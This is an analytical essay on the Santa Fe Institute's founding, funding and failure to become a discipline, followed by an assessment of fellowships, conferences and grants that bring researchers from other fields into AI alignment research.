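George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, advised the Reagan White House on science in the early 1980s and saw distinguished specialists struggle with broad problems. *Conception to birth*, the institute's own history by John German, recounts that in 1982 Cowan began weekly discussions with senior colleagues at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. They wanted a graduate university without departments but could not agree on what it should study. *Review of the Santa Fe Institute* (Dillon, 2001) reports that some favoured computer science. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, thought this too narrow and wanted a synthesis on the scale of plate tectonics or biological evolution.

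To find a subject, the founders invited leading scientists to two workshops in the autumn of 1984 and asked what interested them. About 90 percent accepted, and some 60 people heard the plan. Speakers kept returning to how simple elements produce complex phenomena, so the founders chose "complexity" as their subject. According to Dillon, they deliberately left the term vague so that many sciences would fit. Stephen Wolfram, in *My Part in an Origin Story*, remembers a couple of dozen men at the first workshop, mostly in their sixties. People at that stage of a career can usually try an unfamiliar subject without much professional risk.

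Money was harder to attract than speakers. Gell-Mann hoped for $300 million in endowments, but the budget for 1985 was $83,000, and the institute's first telephone was in a founder's bedroom. In 1987 the staff moved into a former convent, which the diocese rented to them very cheaply. By the early 1990s the founders had given up on the university, but they got the seclusion they wanted. In Edge's *Murray Gell-Mann*, Gell-Mann explains that they avoided Harvard and Stanford because of the "enormous pressure of received ideas" there.

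### Few posts and many visitors

In 2001 Dillon counted about 15 full-time scientists at the institute, all of them postdocs or researchers on multi-year appointments. More than a hundred visitors came each year. The external faculty kept their jobs elsewhere and returned for repeated stays. Philip Anderson, another physicist with a Nobel Prize, joined them in 1989 and described himself in *Complexity II* as a proud "spear-carrier" for the institute. The institute had no departments, and groups formed and dissolved as people's interests changed.

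The institute's characteristic meeting is the integrative workshop, which brings together two or three dozen people for one or two weeks. Everyone presents some work, and then the group looks for links between the contributions. The workshop is longer than a Dagstuhl seminar and, unlike a synthesis centre's working group, doesn't begin with a question that existing data can answer.

Researchers had less freedom than the institute's reputation suggested. Ellen Goldberg, who became president in the mid-1990s, was surprised to find that a place famous for studying leaderless systems was run from the top. The scientists had little say in decisions, and senior members wrote all the grant applications until Goldberg let researchers write their own.

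The founders sought private money to protect their independence, but government money was at least as important at first. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation each gave $250,000 a year for several years from about 1987. The largest early corporate gift, from the bank Citicorp, averaged $250,000 a year, half the two agencies' combined contribution. An institute without a large endowment is also vulnerable in bad financial years. Santa Fe Institute (2011) reported that it had cut spending drastically the previous August, including salaries.

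### Ten economists and ten scientists

Citicorp had lost heavily on its Latin American investments, and its chief executive, John Reed, wanted to know why the bank's economists had not foreseen the trouble. In 1986, at the Russell Sage Foundation, which was starting to fund behavioural economics that year, he happened to meet Robert McCormick Adams, head of the Smithsonian Institution and a supporter of the new Santa Fe Institute. Adams suggested that the institute might help. After a day of discussion in Santa Fe that August, Reed agreed to fund a workshop.

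The meeting took place over two weeks in September 1987. Anderson and Kenneth Arrow, one of the most respected mainstream economists, brought together ten scientists and ten economists. Dillon reports that after almost every economist's talk, the physicists attacked the speaker's attachment to mathematical models and to equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. A later Santa Fe Institute news item gives a milder account, in which the group did not object to the mathematics but thought economists had chosen many assumptions for mathematical convenience. Either way, the economists had to defend premises that their colleagues at home rarely questioned.

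Reed then committed $1 million over four years. *Complexity Economics* (Arthur, Beinhocker and Stanger) describes the resulting programme as the institute's first. W. Brian Arthur, a Stanford economist who had been at the workshop, spent a year recruiting for it. His first recruits included a statistician, a physicist, the computer scientist John Holland and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. *Complexity Economics* (Arthur, 2013) says they "had no clear plans" when they convened in 1988. Arrow and Anderson told Arthur to look at the foundations of economics and see what needed doing.

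One well-known result was an artificial stock market, a computer model built by Arthur, Holland, the physicist Richard Palmer and two colleagues. Standard theory assumes that traders all hold the same correct expectations. In the model, each trader starts with many rough rules for forecasting the price, acts on the ones that have worked lately, and occasionally replaces the worst rules with variations on the best. Holland had invented this method of replacing rules, called a genetic algorithm, to imitate evolution. When the traders revised their rules slowly, prices settled close to what standard theory predicts. When they revised them faster, some began to follow price trends, and the market produced bubbles and crashes.

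The model joined the two sides' work more closely than most papers from synthesis centres do. It answered an economist's question about prices with a method that a computer scientist had borrowed from biology. It also included the standard theory as a special case, which economists might accept more easily than being told they were wrong. But the programmers decided how fast the traders learned, so the model alone can't show which case describes a real market.

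### What economists took up and what they ignored

Arthur defines complexity economics as "non-equilibrium economics". In an interview for Complexity Explorer, the institute's teaching site, he acknowledges that similar ideas had circulated in Europe for decades and that few people noticed the Santa Fe work at first.

SFI Press' *W. Brian Arthur* presents the institute's case for its influence on economics. It says economists once considered the institute's approaches unacceptable, including the study of networks, of agents with limited rationality and of how institutions evolve, but now increasingly treat these three as mainstream. This describes economics fairly, but it doesn't show that the institute caused the change. The study of limited rationality, for example, owes at least as much to Herbert Simon and the behavioural economists.

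Economists seem to have added these ideas to the standard theory rather than replaced it with them. *The evolution of Complexity co-occurring keywords* (2023) discusses one review that reduces complexity to deviations from the usual equilibrium model. It cites another writer who argued that complexity economics was "becoming just economics". Neither view keeps much of the original challenge to economists, which was to stop taking equilibrium as their starting point.

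*From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (2023), by a physicist who works on economic questions, concludes that the Santa Fe Institute's 1987 meeting and its two successors have had only limited influence on mainstream economics. The physicist has heard economists say "been there, done that" and call complexity hype. This testimony carries some weight because the physicist disagrees with those economists and expects the best contributions are still to come.

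The 1987 conference may have changed physicists more than economists. *Three Risky Decades* names it as a possible catalyst for the growth of econophysics, a specialty that applies physicists' methods to markets. Many econophysicists trace their field to a 1991 paper in *Physica A*, a physics journal. Dillon also credits the collaborations with opening new careers to physicists.

The economics programme did train newcomers. By 1998, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI Economics Program*, economists from Cornell and Wisconsin were co-directing it, and John Miller of Carnegie Mellon and Scott Page of Iowa were organising graduate workshops in computational economics. These were something like the summer workshop that served behavioural economics so well. One difference is that behavioural economists wrote models that a referee could check by hand. A simulation has many settings and often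 no proof, so a sceptical referee has more reasons to reject it.

### What the funders influenced

The sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni thinks that the institute's dependence on donors affected its ideas. His paper *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* argues that the concept of a complex adaptive system promotes a Darwinian and capitalist view of the economy. He also argues that the institute organised itself like an agile firm and that its fundraising tends to turn science into a commodity.

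*The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) draws on Erik Baker's 2022 study of the institute, among other works, for its account of the institute's early funding from Citibank, Citicorp's main subsidiary. Li Vigni says the institute's simulation tools helped attract this funding because they offered a way to study financial markets without relying on neoclassical economics.

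The funders clearly influenced which subjects the institute pursued, so a good idea without a patron had less chance. In its first years the institute tried to build research networks on immunology, protein dynamics, artificial intelligence and cognition, but German reports that none of them fully took shape. Economics, which had a million dollars from a banker, became the first real programme.

It is harder to say whether funders also influenced the conclusions. Reed wanted to know why forecasts had failed, and a flattering picture of free markets would have been little use to him. In 2017 the institute headlined a news item *Hayek's market algorithm is not the road to laissez faire*. It later accepted $6.5 million from the Omidyar Network for a five-year theme on political economy, including the inequalities of the modern economy, according to its announcement, *SFI launches new research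 theme emergent political economy*. A donor with different politics therefore paid for different questions. This supports the charge that money directs the research, but not that it always directs it towards capitalism.

### Why complexity science did not become a discipline

Li Vigni's broader criticism is that complexity science never became an autonomous field. Li Vigni's *Complexity sciences* treats a discipline as a way for a profession to govern itself. A discipline needs its own training, especially doctorates, its own journals, societies and departments, and support from governments, industry or the public. If these are in place, employers hire people because they are qualified in that discipline.

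His evidence comes from 198 interviews with 170 people in Europe and the United States, 115 of them complexity scientists, along with visits to about a dozen laboratories and the institute's archives. He chose the institutes in Santa Fe and Paris as his main cases, so he knows these two communities better than the rest.

| Part of a discipline | What Li Vigni found |
|---|---|
| Institutes | A couple in 1980, more than ten by 1994, twenty by 2001, forty by 2005 and sixty by 2010 |
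| Doctoral programmes | Three examples, only one of which covers the institute's main theories and tools |
| Master's programmes | Somewhat more common, but usually limited to a few specialties |
| Journal | *Complexity*, which members passed over for journals in their own disciplines |
| Society | A European one, which grew out of a conference in 2004 |
| Belief in a discipline | 6 of 115 complexity scientists |

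The last figure is striking because the institute had set out to create a general science of complexity. Five of the six who still believed in such a science were what Li Vigni calls "scientific entrepreneurs", people who raise money and build institutions.

He explains the failure largely by how the founders won legitimacy. They relied on their own reputations, and Cowan said in 1988 that having so many Nobel laureates and academy members made complexity "look more respectable". They courted journalists, who wrote admiring bestsellers. They also kept the definition of a complex system broad enough to cover almost anything, from a cell to a stock market. All of this helped raise money and attract visitors, but it left the field with no common body of knowledge to teach. Members with secure posts elsewhere also had little reason to give up their old disciplines for a new one.

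The publicity eventually attracted critics too. In 1995 the journalist John Horgan, writing in *Scientific American*, accused the institute of flaky, "fact-free" science. According to Li Vigni, the institute's boards then removed some people and officially abandoned the search for a general theory. Researchers turned to narrower theories that still crossed disciplines, on subjects such as ageing, contagion and the growth of cities. Dillon, who interviewed people at the institute, gives a gentler account in which Goldberg thought many of the accusations unfair but saw that some scientists answered hard questions with "hand-waving".

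A magazine article seems unlikely to have ended a scientific programme. Horgan was partly reporting doubts that scientists at the institute already had. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist and one of the institute's founders, told him that some colleagues had too high a "mouth-to-brain ratio". If the general theory had been making good predictions, its supporters could have ignored the article. Perhaps cells, cities and markets have too little in common for one theory to cover them, in which case better journals and more doctorates would not have saved the programme. Li Vigni's interviews can show how the founders sought support, but they can't rule out this simpler explanation.

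The field also had recruits, which cybernetics had most obviously lacked. The institute began its Complex Systems Summer Schools in 1988, and more than a thousand students had attended by 2010, far more than took Delbrück's phage course. But phage students learned to do the same experiments on the same few viruses, whereas complexity students learned methods they could apply to whatever they already studied. A course in such methods gives people little reason to change their profession. Frickel and Gross's proposition about contact with recruits therefore needs a qualification, because it matters what the recruits learn and whether anyone will hire them for it.

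### How money and neighbours helped to make the field computational

Most complexity institutes have computers but no laboratories. Historians and complexity scientists usually attribute this to the subject matter, since nobody can experiment on a whole city, or to the spread of cheap computers. Li Vigni (2025) thinks these explanations are too easy, because the founders had planned for experiments.

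The archives hold a 1984 plan to raise $230 million. It set aside $80 million for forty professorial chairs, $60 million to hire a hundred scientists, and $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms. Gell-Mann expected experimental and observational work alongside the theory. The founders never raised anything close to this, and the institute's annual budget levelled off at around $12 million in the early 2000s.

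Lack of money also determined where the institute settled. In 1993 it wanted to buy a mansion in a quiet residential area in the hills above Santa Fe. Neighbours complained about traffic, the loss of green space and what might happen to the building if the institute went bankrupt, and some suspected the institute was a government think tank. The city approved the purchase but prohibited laboratories and student dormitories. The institute's vice president assured officials that "the only experiments are conducted on whiteboards and computers".

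The dispute with the neighbours was probably the least important reason the institute had no laboratory. It had already gone nine years without one when the dispute began. Daniel Stein, a physicist who was there in the early years, told Li Vigni that an experimental programme would have cost far more than the founders could raise, and that the agreement with the city then ended the debate. The commitment on laboratories concerned chemicals, biological work and hazardous materials. It would not clearly have covered the experiments that economists run with volunteers at computers, but the institute did not build a laboratory for those either.

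The founders' training explains more, because people tend to set up the kind of research they know how to do. Li Vigni lists the culture of physics first among his three causes. In 2001, of the 26 students and researchers whose backgrounds he counted, 11 came from physics, 8 from computer science or mathematics, 4 from the life sciences and 2 from economics.

This imbalance affected conversations between disciplines. After a workshop on the prehistoric American Southwest, the archaeologist George Gumerman wrote to Gell-Mann that the meeting seemed to be based on the assumption that archaeologists could learn about complexity only from the institute's experts. He wondered whether his own ideas about it interested them. Li Vigni calls the founders' project a conquest of other disciplines. That is too strong for the economics workshop, where Arrow helped to choose the participants and an economist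 ran the programme that followed. But conquest is a real danger whenever people from one discipline run the institute and supply most of the methods.

The institute was also easy to imitate because it was purely theoretical. A new centre needs only offices, some computers and money for visitors, so a university can open one even when budgets are tight. If Santa Fe's founders had raised the $230 million they wanted, they might have built a better institute, but one too expensive for others to copy. The directors of the centres in Lyon and Barcelona had been external professors at Santa Fe, and others learned the model from its books and summer schools.

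### Influence without a discipline

Defenders of the institute can reply that it never needed to create a discipline. David Pines, one of the founders, recalled that universities were bad at nurturing new fields and that the founders wanted to help those fields grow. On this view, the institute succeeds when an ecologist or an economist uses its methods in their own field. Since the late 1990s, its bulletin has described complexity more often as a way of thinking than as a discipline.

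This reply is partly an adjustment after the fact. In 1990 the institute was still telling the National Science Foundation that it wanted to organise a general science of complexity, and it changed its language only after that effort failed. But an unplanned outcome can still be valuable, and Li Vigni's account of what remains is fairly sympathetic. He calls complexity science a scientific platform, a place where people from minority specialties meet, share tools and money, and return to their disciplines in a stronger position.

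Computational epidemiology shows how this can work. In the 2000s a small number of physicists who studied networks began to simulate epidemics. Public health specialists were reluctant at first to accept them as peers. Some gradually won acceptance because their models predicted well and they spent time with health officials. They had to persuade an existing profession, but they did not need a department of complexity science.

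The available counts are much better evidence of whether complexity science became a discipline than of how much influence the Santa Fe Institute had. With so few doctoral programmes, complexity science plainly doesn't train or hire its own successors on any scale. The sixty institutes are weak evidence of Santa Fe's influence, because Li Vigni found that some were older than Santa Fe, some used the label mainly for convenience, and others ignored or even despised Santa Fe. He attributes the rapid growth after 2000 largely to the success of network theory. The European Commission also spent more than €100 million on complex systems between 2004 and 2015, and some centres have since closed.

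Counting papers can instead understate the institute's influence. *The evolution of Complexity co-occurring keywords* cites a review that found 523 articles by searching Google Scholar for terms from economics and complexity together. That is very few for a subject as large as economics. But the search would miss economists who use network models without mentioning complexity, and these are the economists the institute's defenders would expect to find. It would be more informative to trace citations to the 1988 programme's papers and check what share came from leading economics journals, and whether those articles used the Santa Fe methods or only mentioned them.

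Even if the influence is large, much of the harm from having no discipline falls on younger researchers. An eminent physicist can spend a few weeks a year in Santa Fe and return to a permanent post, but a postdoc who has spent several years on complexity must convince a hiring committee that the work contains enough physics or enough economics. Li Vigni reports that such people may have trouble finding permanent jobs. Some researchers avoid the word "complexity". A German biophysicist told him about a project whose members considered putting it in the title, then decided that it was "too oversold".

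## How alignment has brought in researchers from other fields

A neuroscientist or economist who moves into alignment takes much the same career risk as a young complexity researcher. Alignment organisations have tried to make the move easier with summer fellowships, residential conferences, workshops held just before the big machine-learning meetings, and grants for people who stay in their own departments. The organisers have published much more about who took part than about what those people did afterwards.

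### What the field took from history

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first alignment organisations, published Muehlhauser's 2014 interview with Frickel. Muehlhauser asked who could put the theory of intellectual movements to practical use. Frickel suggested academics who hope to change the direction of their own field, but said the theory was "still under development" as a recipe. Frickel also praised Parker and Hackett's study, which drew on the Resilience Alliance's island meetings to examine how emotions drive such movements.

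Three years later, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) looked for lessons that a funder could use. The foundation that published it, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to build up the field of research on the risks of advanced AI, so Muehlhauser favoured cases that resembled that field. The main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that they "often work".

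"Often" doesn't specify a success rate. Muehlhauser also chose cases partly because good sources existed, and he studied only bioethics in any depth. But the report includes two fields that barely grew, which makes it more useful than a collection of success stories.

Bioethics succeeded because philosophers and theologians took up ethical questions that American doctors mostly preferred to leave alone. Heart transplants and medical scandals had raised these questions in the 1960s. Foundations paid for the first centres, including the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When courts and government commissions later needed experts, bioethicists were available. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did, and teachers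 could use a textbook by bioethicists.

Open Philanthropy's report puts early funding for bioethics at $10–20 million up to the end of the 1970s. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, but also that the funders "got lucky". Alignment funders are unlikely to be as lucky, because AI companies employ their own alignment researchers. Economists and neuroscientists can add to what those researchers know but probably won't replace them as the recognised experts.

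The two disappointing cases are cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology. In both, early advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thinks the resulting hostility may have stunted both fields' growth. The warning applies to alignment researchers, who need help from scientists in neighbouring fields.

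### PIBBSS, a fellowship for outsiders

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is the fellowship with the most detailed public record. Its parent organisation has renamed itself Principles of Intelligence but kept the old name for the fellowship. Most fellows have a doctorate or are close to finishing one. Each spends about three months on a project, usually with a mentor who already works on alignment.

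The first PIBBSS cohort, in 2022, had about five philosophers, four people from physics and complex systems, four from the brain sciences, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Before the summer, they spent six weeks in a reading group on the risks of AI. PIBBSS then paid them $3,000 a month and held two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague.

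The organisers have since brought fellows together for longer.

| Summer | Fellows | Time in one place |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | Two retreats, with an optional shared office in Prague |
| 2023 | 18 | Two retreats and six weeks in Prague |
| 2024 | 12 | One retreat and three months in London |

In *Retrospective*, their account of running the 2023 programme, Nora and Dusan believe that the six weeks together contributed significantly to the fellows' research and motivation. They may be right, but several other things also changed that year. Fellows had to submit three progress reports and present their work at a closing symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. The 2023 fellows also had, on average, about three years more research experience than the 2022 fellows, so they would probably have produced better work anywhere.

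The 2024 cohort spent twice as long in one place, yet PIBBSS's *Retrospective* for that year lists the need for better cohesion among the fellows. The fellows shared a London office with many other AI safety researchers. They liked the busy atmosphere, but the office lacked the kind of boundary that Collins thinks a group needs to bond. The organisers had also cut the closing retreat to save money, and later concluded they had underestimated its value. A few days of seclusion may do more for a group's cohesion than several extra weeks in a busy office, though one cohort is too little evidence to establish this.

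PIBBSS has estimated that one extra fellow costs about $30,000 for three months, or roughly $330 a day. That is close to the daily amount the LTER Network allowed for each member of a working group, although PIBBSS also pays a stipend. Open Philanthropy recommended a $239,000 grant for the fellowship in March 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*, and three grants totalling almost $1.7 million in 2025, according to the wiki's page on that year's funding.

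After a summer round in London, PIBBSS announced the first southern round of its fellowship, for about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It offers fellows $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. Applicants complete a written stage and then several interviews, during which the organisers help them develop a project and find a mentor.

### Where outside knowledge was hard to use

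After its first summer, PIBBSS compared how well different kinds of project had gone. Slightly more than half the projects were about the foundations of intelligence. These dealt with agent foundations (the abstract theory of what agents and goals are), complex systems, or the nature of minds, and roughly half of them gained momentum.

The organisers think these projects went well because the fellows could keep most of their vocabulary. Someone who studies adaptation in ecosystems can study adaptation in AI systems without first learning new terms. But such work helps alignment only indirectly, for example by making it easier to predict how future systems will behave.

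Projects on prosaic alignment, which deals with the machine-learning systems that companies build, were harder. About five fellows tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology, cognitive science and statistical mechanics to its foundations. Mentors were less excited by the results, and the fellows who did well were mostly those who already knew some machine learning. This is a small sample, but the Harvard symposia showed a similar pattern.

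In an anonymous comment quoted by Nora and Dusan, a 2023 fellow who tried to use neuroscience said that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one", and that some may be useless in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. But the fellow thought one approach, which studies the geometry of activity across many neurons, was worth adding to the existing methods. Finding out which tools fail is a useful result for a summer, although it would add little to a count of publications.

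By 2024 the projects had moved closer to machine learning, and at least seven of the twelve concerned language models or the workings of neural networks. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Clarke found that these features tend to occur together in patterns rather than independently. One mentor described some of the cohort's research as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability), a measured assessment that is more believable than the usual praise in such reports.

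PIBBSS welcomed the closer engagement with current AI systems but wanted a better balance of research directions in future. These aims conflict to some extent. Fellows who are fluent in machine learning will more easily produce work that alignment researchers can use, but they are also more likely to have been entering the field already and may have less to offer from outside it.

The fellowship has had more trouble attracting social scientists. In 2022 the organisers thought they had done badly with legal and political theory and the study of economic institutions, and in 2023 most projects again drew on natural rather than social systems. Even a few social scientists may make a useful contribution, however. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the few exceptions in 2023, published a paper on using liability law to make AI developers pay for the catastrophic risks they create. Weil didn't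 need to master neural networks, since the problem was already a legal one. In 2025 PIBBSS added a track on cooperation between AI systems, a subject to which economists could clearly contribute.

### What the organisers counted

PIBBSS estimated that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in its first cohort had made interesting progress on a promising line of research, and that the programme had led to three to five long-term collaborations. The organisers also believed they had significantly changed the paths of 12 fellows, mostly because these fellows had known little or nothing about alignment beforehand.

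Funders would most like to trust that last number, but fellows who knew little about alignment in June might have come to it by the following June without the fellowship. They were already interested enough to apply, and public interest in AI surged after ChatGPT appeared that November. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would have been just as exposed to this surge, so PIBBSS could follow them to see how many entered alignment anyway.

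The mentors were mostly satisfied. In 2022, eight of the ten who answered a survey said that mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. In 2024, six of eight rated the outcome 7 out of 10 or higher. Their satisfaction matters because mentors are scarce and would presumably stop volunteering if the work bored them. But four of the fourteen mentors in 2022 didn't answer, and those who did were partly judging their own supervision.

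One 2023 fellow reported that, through the programme, they had seriously collaborated on research with five people and on engineering with two, and felt comfortable approaching about 30 new people with research questions. Other programmes might count all 30 as a success, although only a few had led to joint work by the time of the survey.

None of the retrospectives gives the share of fellows still working on alignment a year later. Nora and Dusan report that people from the 2023 cohort went on to teach university courses on AI safety, join research organisations or become research affiliates of PIBBSS itself. According to the call for the Cape Town programme, "over 73 alumni" have gone on to roles in government, laboratories, universities and independent research. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total, and another cohort or so would bring that to about 73, so the figure seems to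 include everyone who has taken part rather than only those who stayed in the field.

### Theorists at Lighthaven and in Sydney

ILIAD, an annual conference on the mathematics of alignment, brings people together for days instead of months. It takes place at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, where some participants also sleep. For the first meeting, in 2024, ILIAD offered shared rooms for up to 60 percent of participants. People apply to attend, tickets are free, and those who need help with travel and accommodation can ask for it.

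Much of ILIAD's programme is an unconference, in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. ILIAD expected more than 100 people in 2024, and its listed speakers included the physicist James Crutchfield, who helped develop computational mechanics, a theory of how systems store and process information. For August 2026, ILIAD announced a five-day event with a planned attendance of 150 to 200. That is within the 200-person limit of a Gordon conference, but ILIAD has much less control over who speaks.

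The format suits theorists, who can make progress with only a whiteboard. Mathematicians and physicists also know much of the vocabulary already. An economist or a field biologist might find five days of self-organised mathematics harder to join, because an unconference has no introductory course and newcomers have to propose topics that other people want to discuss.

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute brought alignment to a place where mathematicians already gathered, running a six-week programme in November and December 2025. The institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* explains that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". The main aim was therefore to work out guiding questions with people at the forefront of AI development. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about interpretability, and a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute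 took questions about the wider field.

This is a sensible goal for a first meeting, and easier to judge than a hope that new ideas will emerge. An evaluator could check whether the organisers produced a list of questions and whether mathematicians new to alignment have since worked on them. The published programme shows only the talks, many of them by people already working on alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, gave 7 of about 30 sessions.

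PIBBSS and ILIAD have also planned a six-week joint residency in London for mathematicians and physicists. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* lists stipends of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. PIBBSS's target is for residents to go on to win philanthropic money for new research groups or other projects, which is easier to verify than "connections" or "exposure". But a grant would be weaker evidence of the residency's success than it seems, because alignment has few philanthropic funders and they may know the organisers well.

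### Workshops beside the large conferences

FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, instead holds Alignment Workshops where machine-learning researchers already are. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports 129 participants at a one-day meeting just before ICML, one of the field's main conferences, followed by an informal unconference. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (FAR.AI Staff, 2025) reports more than 300 at the next year's workshop, held immediately before NeurIPS. In 2026 more than 200 people came to a two-day meeting in London, and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* reports nearly 200 at a meeting alongside ICML in July.

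This timing saves participants a separate trip, which makes it easier to introduce machine-learning researchers to alignment. It does little to reach economists or neuroscientists, who mostly don't attend those conferences. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists a programme committee that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and two universities, and most of the talks were about testing, securing or understanding AI models. The workshops seem better at connecting alignment with the rest of machine learning than at bringing in more distant disciplines.

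But they may be friendly to newcomers. *My First AI Safety Workshop*, an account of the London meeting, describes far more conversations than its writer had planned, with people willing to talk regardless of seniority. The writer thinks selective admission helped, because everyone had passed a certain bar and so trusted one another a little from the start. Selection may produce a weaker form of the trust that the Resilience Alliance built, in an afternoon rather than over days, but only among those admitted.

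Effective Altruism Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, is larger and broader. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and has supplied alignment with much of its early money and many of its people. Attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, and the organisers use the number of new "connections" as a measure of success, though these are only acquaintances. Most attendees come because they are already interested in the movement, which limits its reach among academics who have never heard of it.

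### Paying researchers to stay where they are

The Alignment Project pays researchers from any discipline to work on alignment at their own institutions, so they don't have to move. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with a group of companies, charities and public agencies. Some researchers also receive computing time and advice from the institute's staff.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute asked 101 applicants for full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. The successful projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

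The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled about £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000. At the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, that average is about $600,000, as much as PIBBSS would spend on twenty extra fellows. The comparison is rough, because a grant can pay for several people over a longer period. But funders do face a choice between introducing many young researchers to alignment and giving a few established ones enough money to change what their groups work on.

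The project funded senior researchers who would be unlikely to spend a summer as fellows. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won a grant to apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are using ideas from physics to make the results of AI training more predictable. Another grant went to LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so not all of the 60 projects come from newcomers. The most useful number for judging whether the money brought in outsiders would be how many of them do.

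The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions for particular disciplines and advises readers to skip to their own. This helps outsiders find relevant problems. It also follows Frickel and Gross's advice to connect with what people in a field already care about.

*UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), a post on a chat forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, invited them to a three-day meeting in London that October. The invitation was partly meant to attract complexity theorists and software verifiers who had never worked on AI safety. The first reply was "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving could answer with a link to a page written for complexity theorists. A general appeal about the dangers of AI would have left the reader to work out why complexity theory was relevant.

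Grants have weaknesses too. A group that stays in its department has less reason to learn what alignment researchers consider important, which may be why the institute added the conference and offered advice from its staff. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are among the other backers. These companies have a legitimate interest in the research, but they may also influence which subjects grow, as Citicorp did at Santa Fe.

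Continuity of funding is a more immediate problem. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute expected to open a second funding round that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An economist who has just hired a postdoc to work on alignment needs to know whether there will be money to hire another. Projects that join distant disciplines may also still look unpromising when their first grants run out, because recognition for such work tends to come late.

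The 41 finalists who won nothing in the first round are a good comparison group, because they had passed the same first review as the winners and received the same help with their proposals. If many of them work on alignment anyway, the grants changed less than it appears. Reviewers presumably chose the stronger proposals, so the comparison would still favour the winners, but much less than a comparison with academics in general would.

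### A small community that publishes in its own places

The organisers of these programmes supply almost all of the figures on their results, and no outside evaluation of them seems to exist.

| Programme | Length | People or projects | Main results reported by organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | About three months | 12–20 fellows | Projects, ratings by mentors, later jobs |
| ILIAD | Five days | 100–200 people | Attendance and topics |
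| FAR.AI workshops | One or two days | 129 to more than 300 people | Attendance and talks |
| Alignment Project | Varies by grant | 60 projects | Grants awarded |

Co-authorship data could provide an independent check, for example by showing whether alignment researchers write mainly with one another or with people from other fields. But a study of journal and conference papers would miss much of the work, including partnerships that produced only forum posts. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, about a smaller programme in alignment theory, notes that AI safety researchers around the online forum LessWrong have an "especially low rate" of publishing where academics usually do. Such a study would therefore represent alignment researchers at universities and AI companies better than the independent theorists whom ILIAD attracts.

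The programmes' participant lists suggest that the theoretical community is small. Five of the six confirmed attendees ILIAD named for its second meeting had been listed as speakers a year earlier. One of the five, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, then helped organise the programme in Sydney, where Kosoy, another speaker on the 2024 list, gave the most talks. Organisers advertise their best-known guests, so these lists exaggerate the overlap. Some repetition is desirable, since people who keep meeting seem more likely to work together. But newcomers may find it hard to join a group whose members all know one another, as happened in social-ecological research.

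Organisers disagree about where newcomers should publish. After 2022, PIBBSS complained that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for papers when forum posts would have brought their ideas to other alignment researchers sooner. The Dovetail retrospective treats the lack of academic publications as mostly a mistake, because it makes the work hard for other researchers to assess. Both have a point. Waiting for a paper delays the alignment community by some months, but a postdoc who has only forum posts to show for a summer may not get the next job.

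PIBBSS seems to have moved towards papers since then, as it reported more publication-ready work in 2024. In early 2026, its parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence, was also recruiting postdocs with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, to work on the mathematics of interpretability for two years rather than just a summer. The posts paid 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The mentors include mathematicians as well as AI safety researchers, so a postdoc can earn a reputation in both fields. However, the posts are still temporary and are only for people with a strong mathematical background.

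## Which formats suit complex systems, neuroscience and economics

Alignment programmes mostly offer outsiders a summer or a few days among alignment researchers, whatever their discipline. But a network scientist who needs only a laptop can get away more easily than a neuroscientist who runs an animal laboratory, and a young economist has to consider the job market. Nobody seems to have tested which format works best for which discipline. The evidence comes mainly from ecologists, medical researchers and political scientists, so applying it to alignment takes some guesswork.

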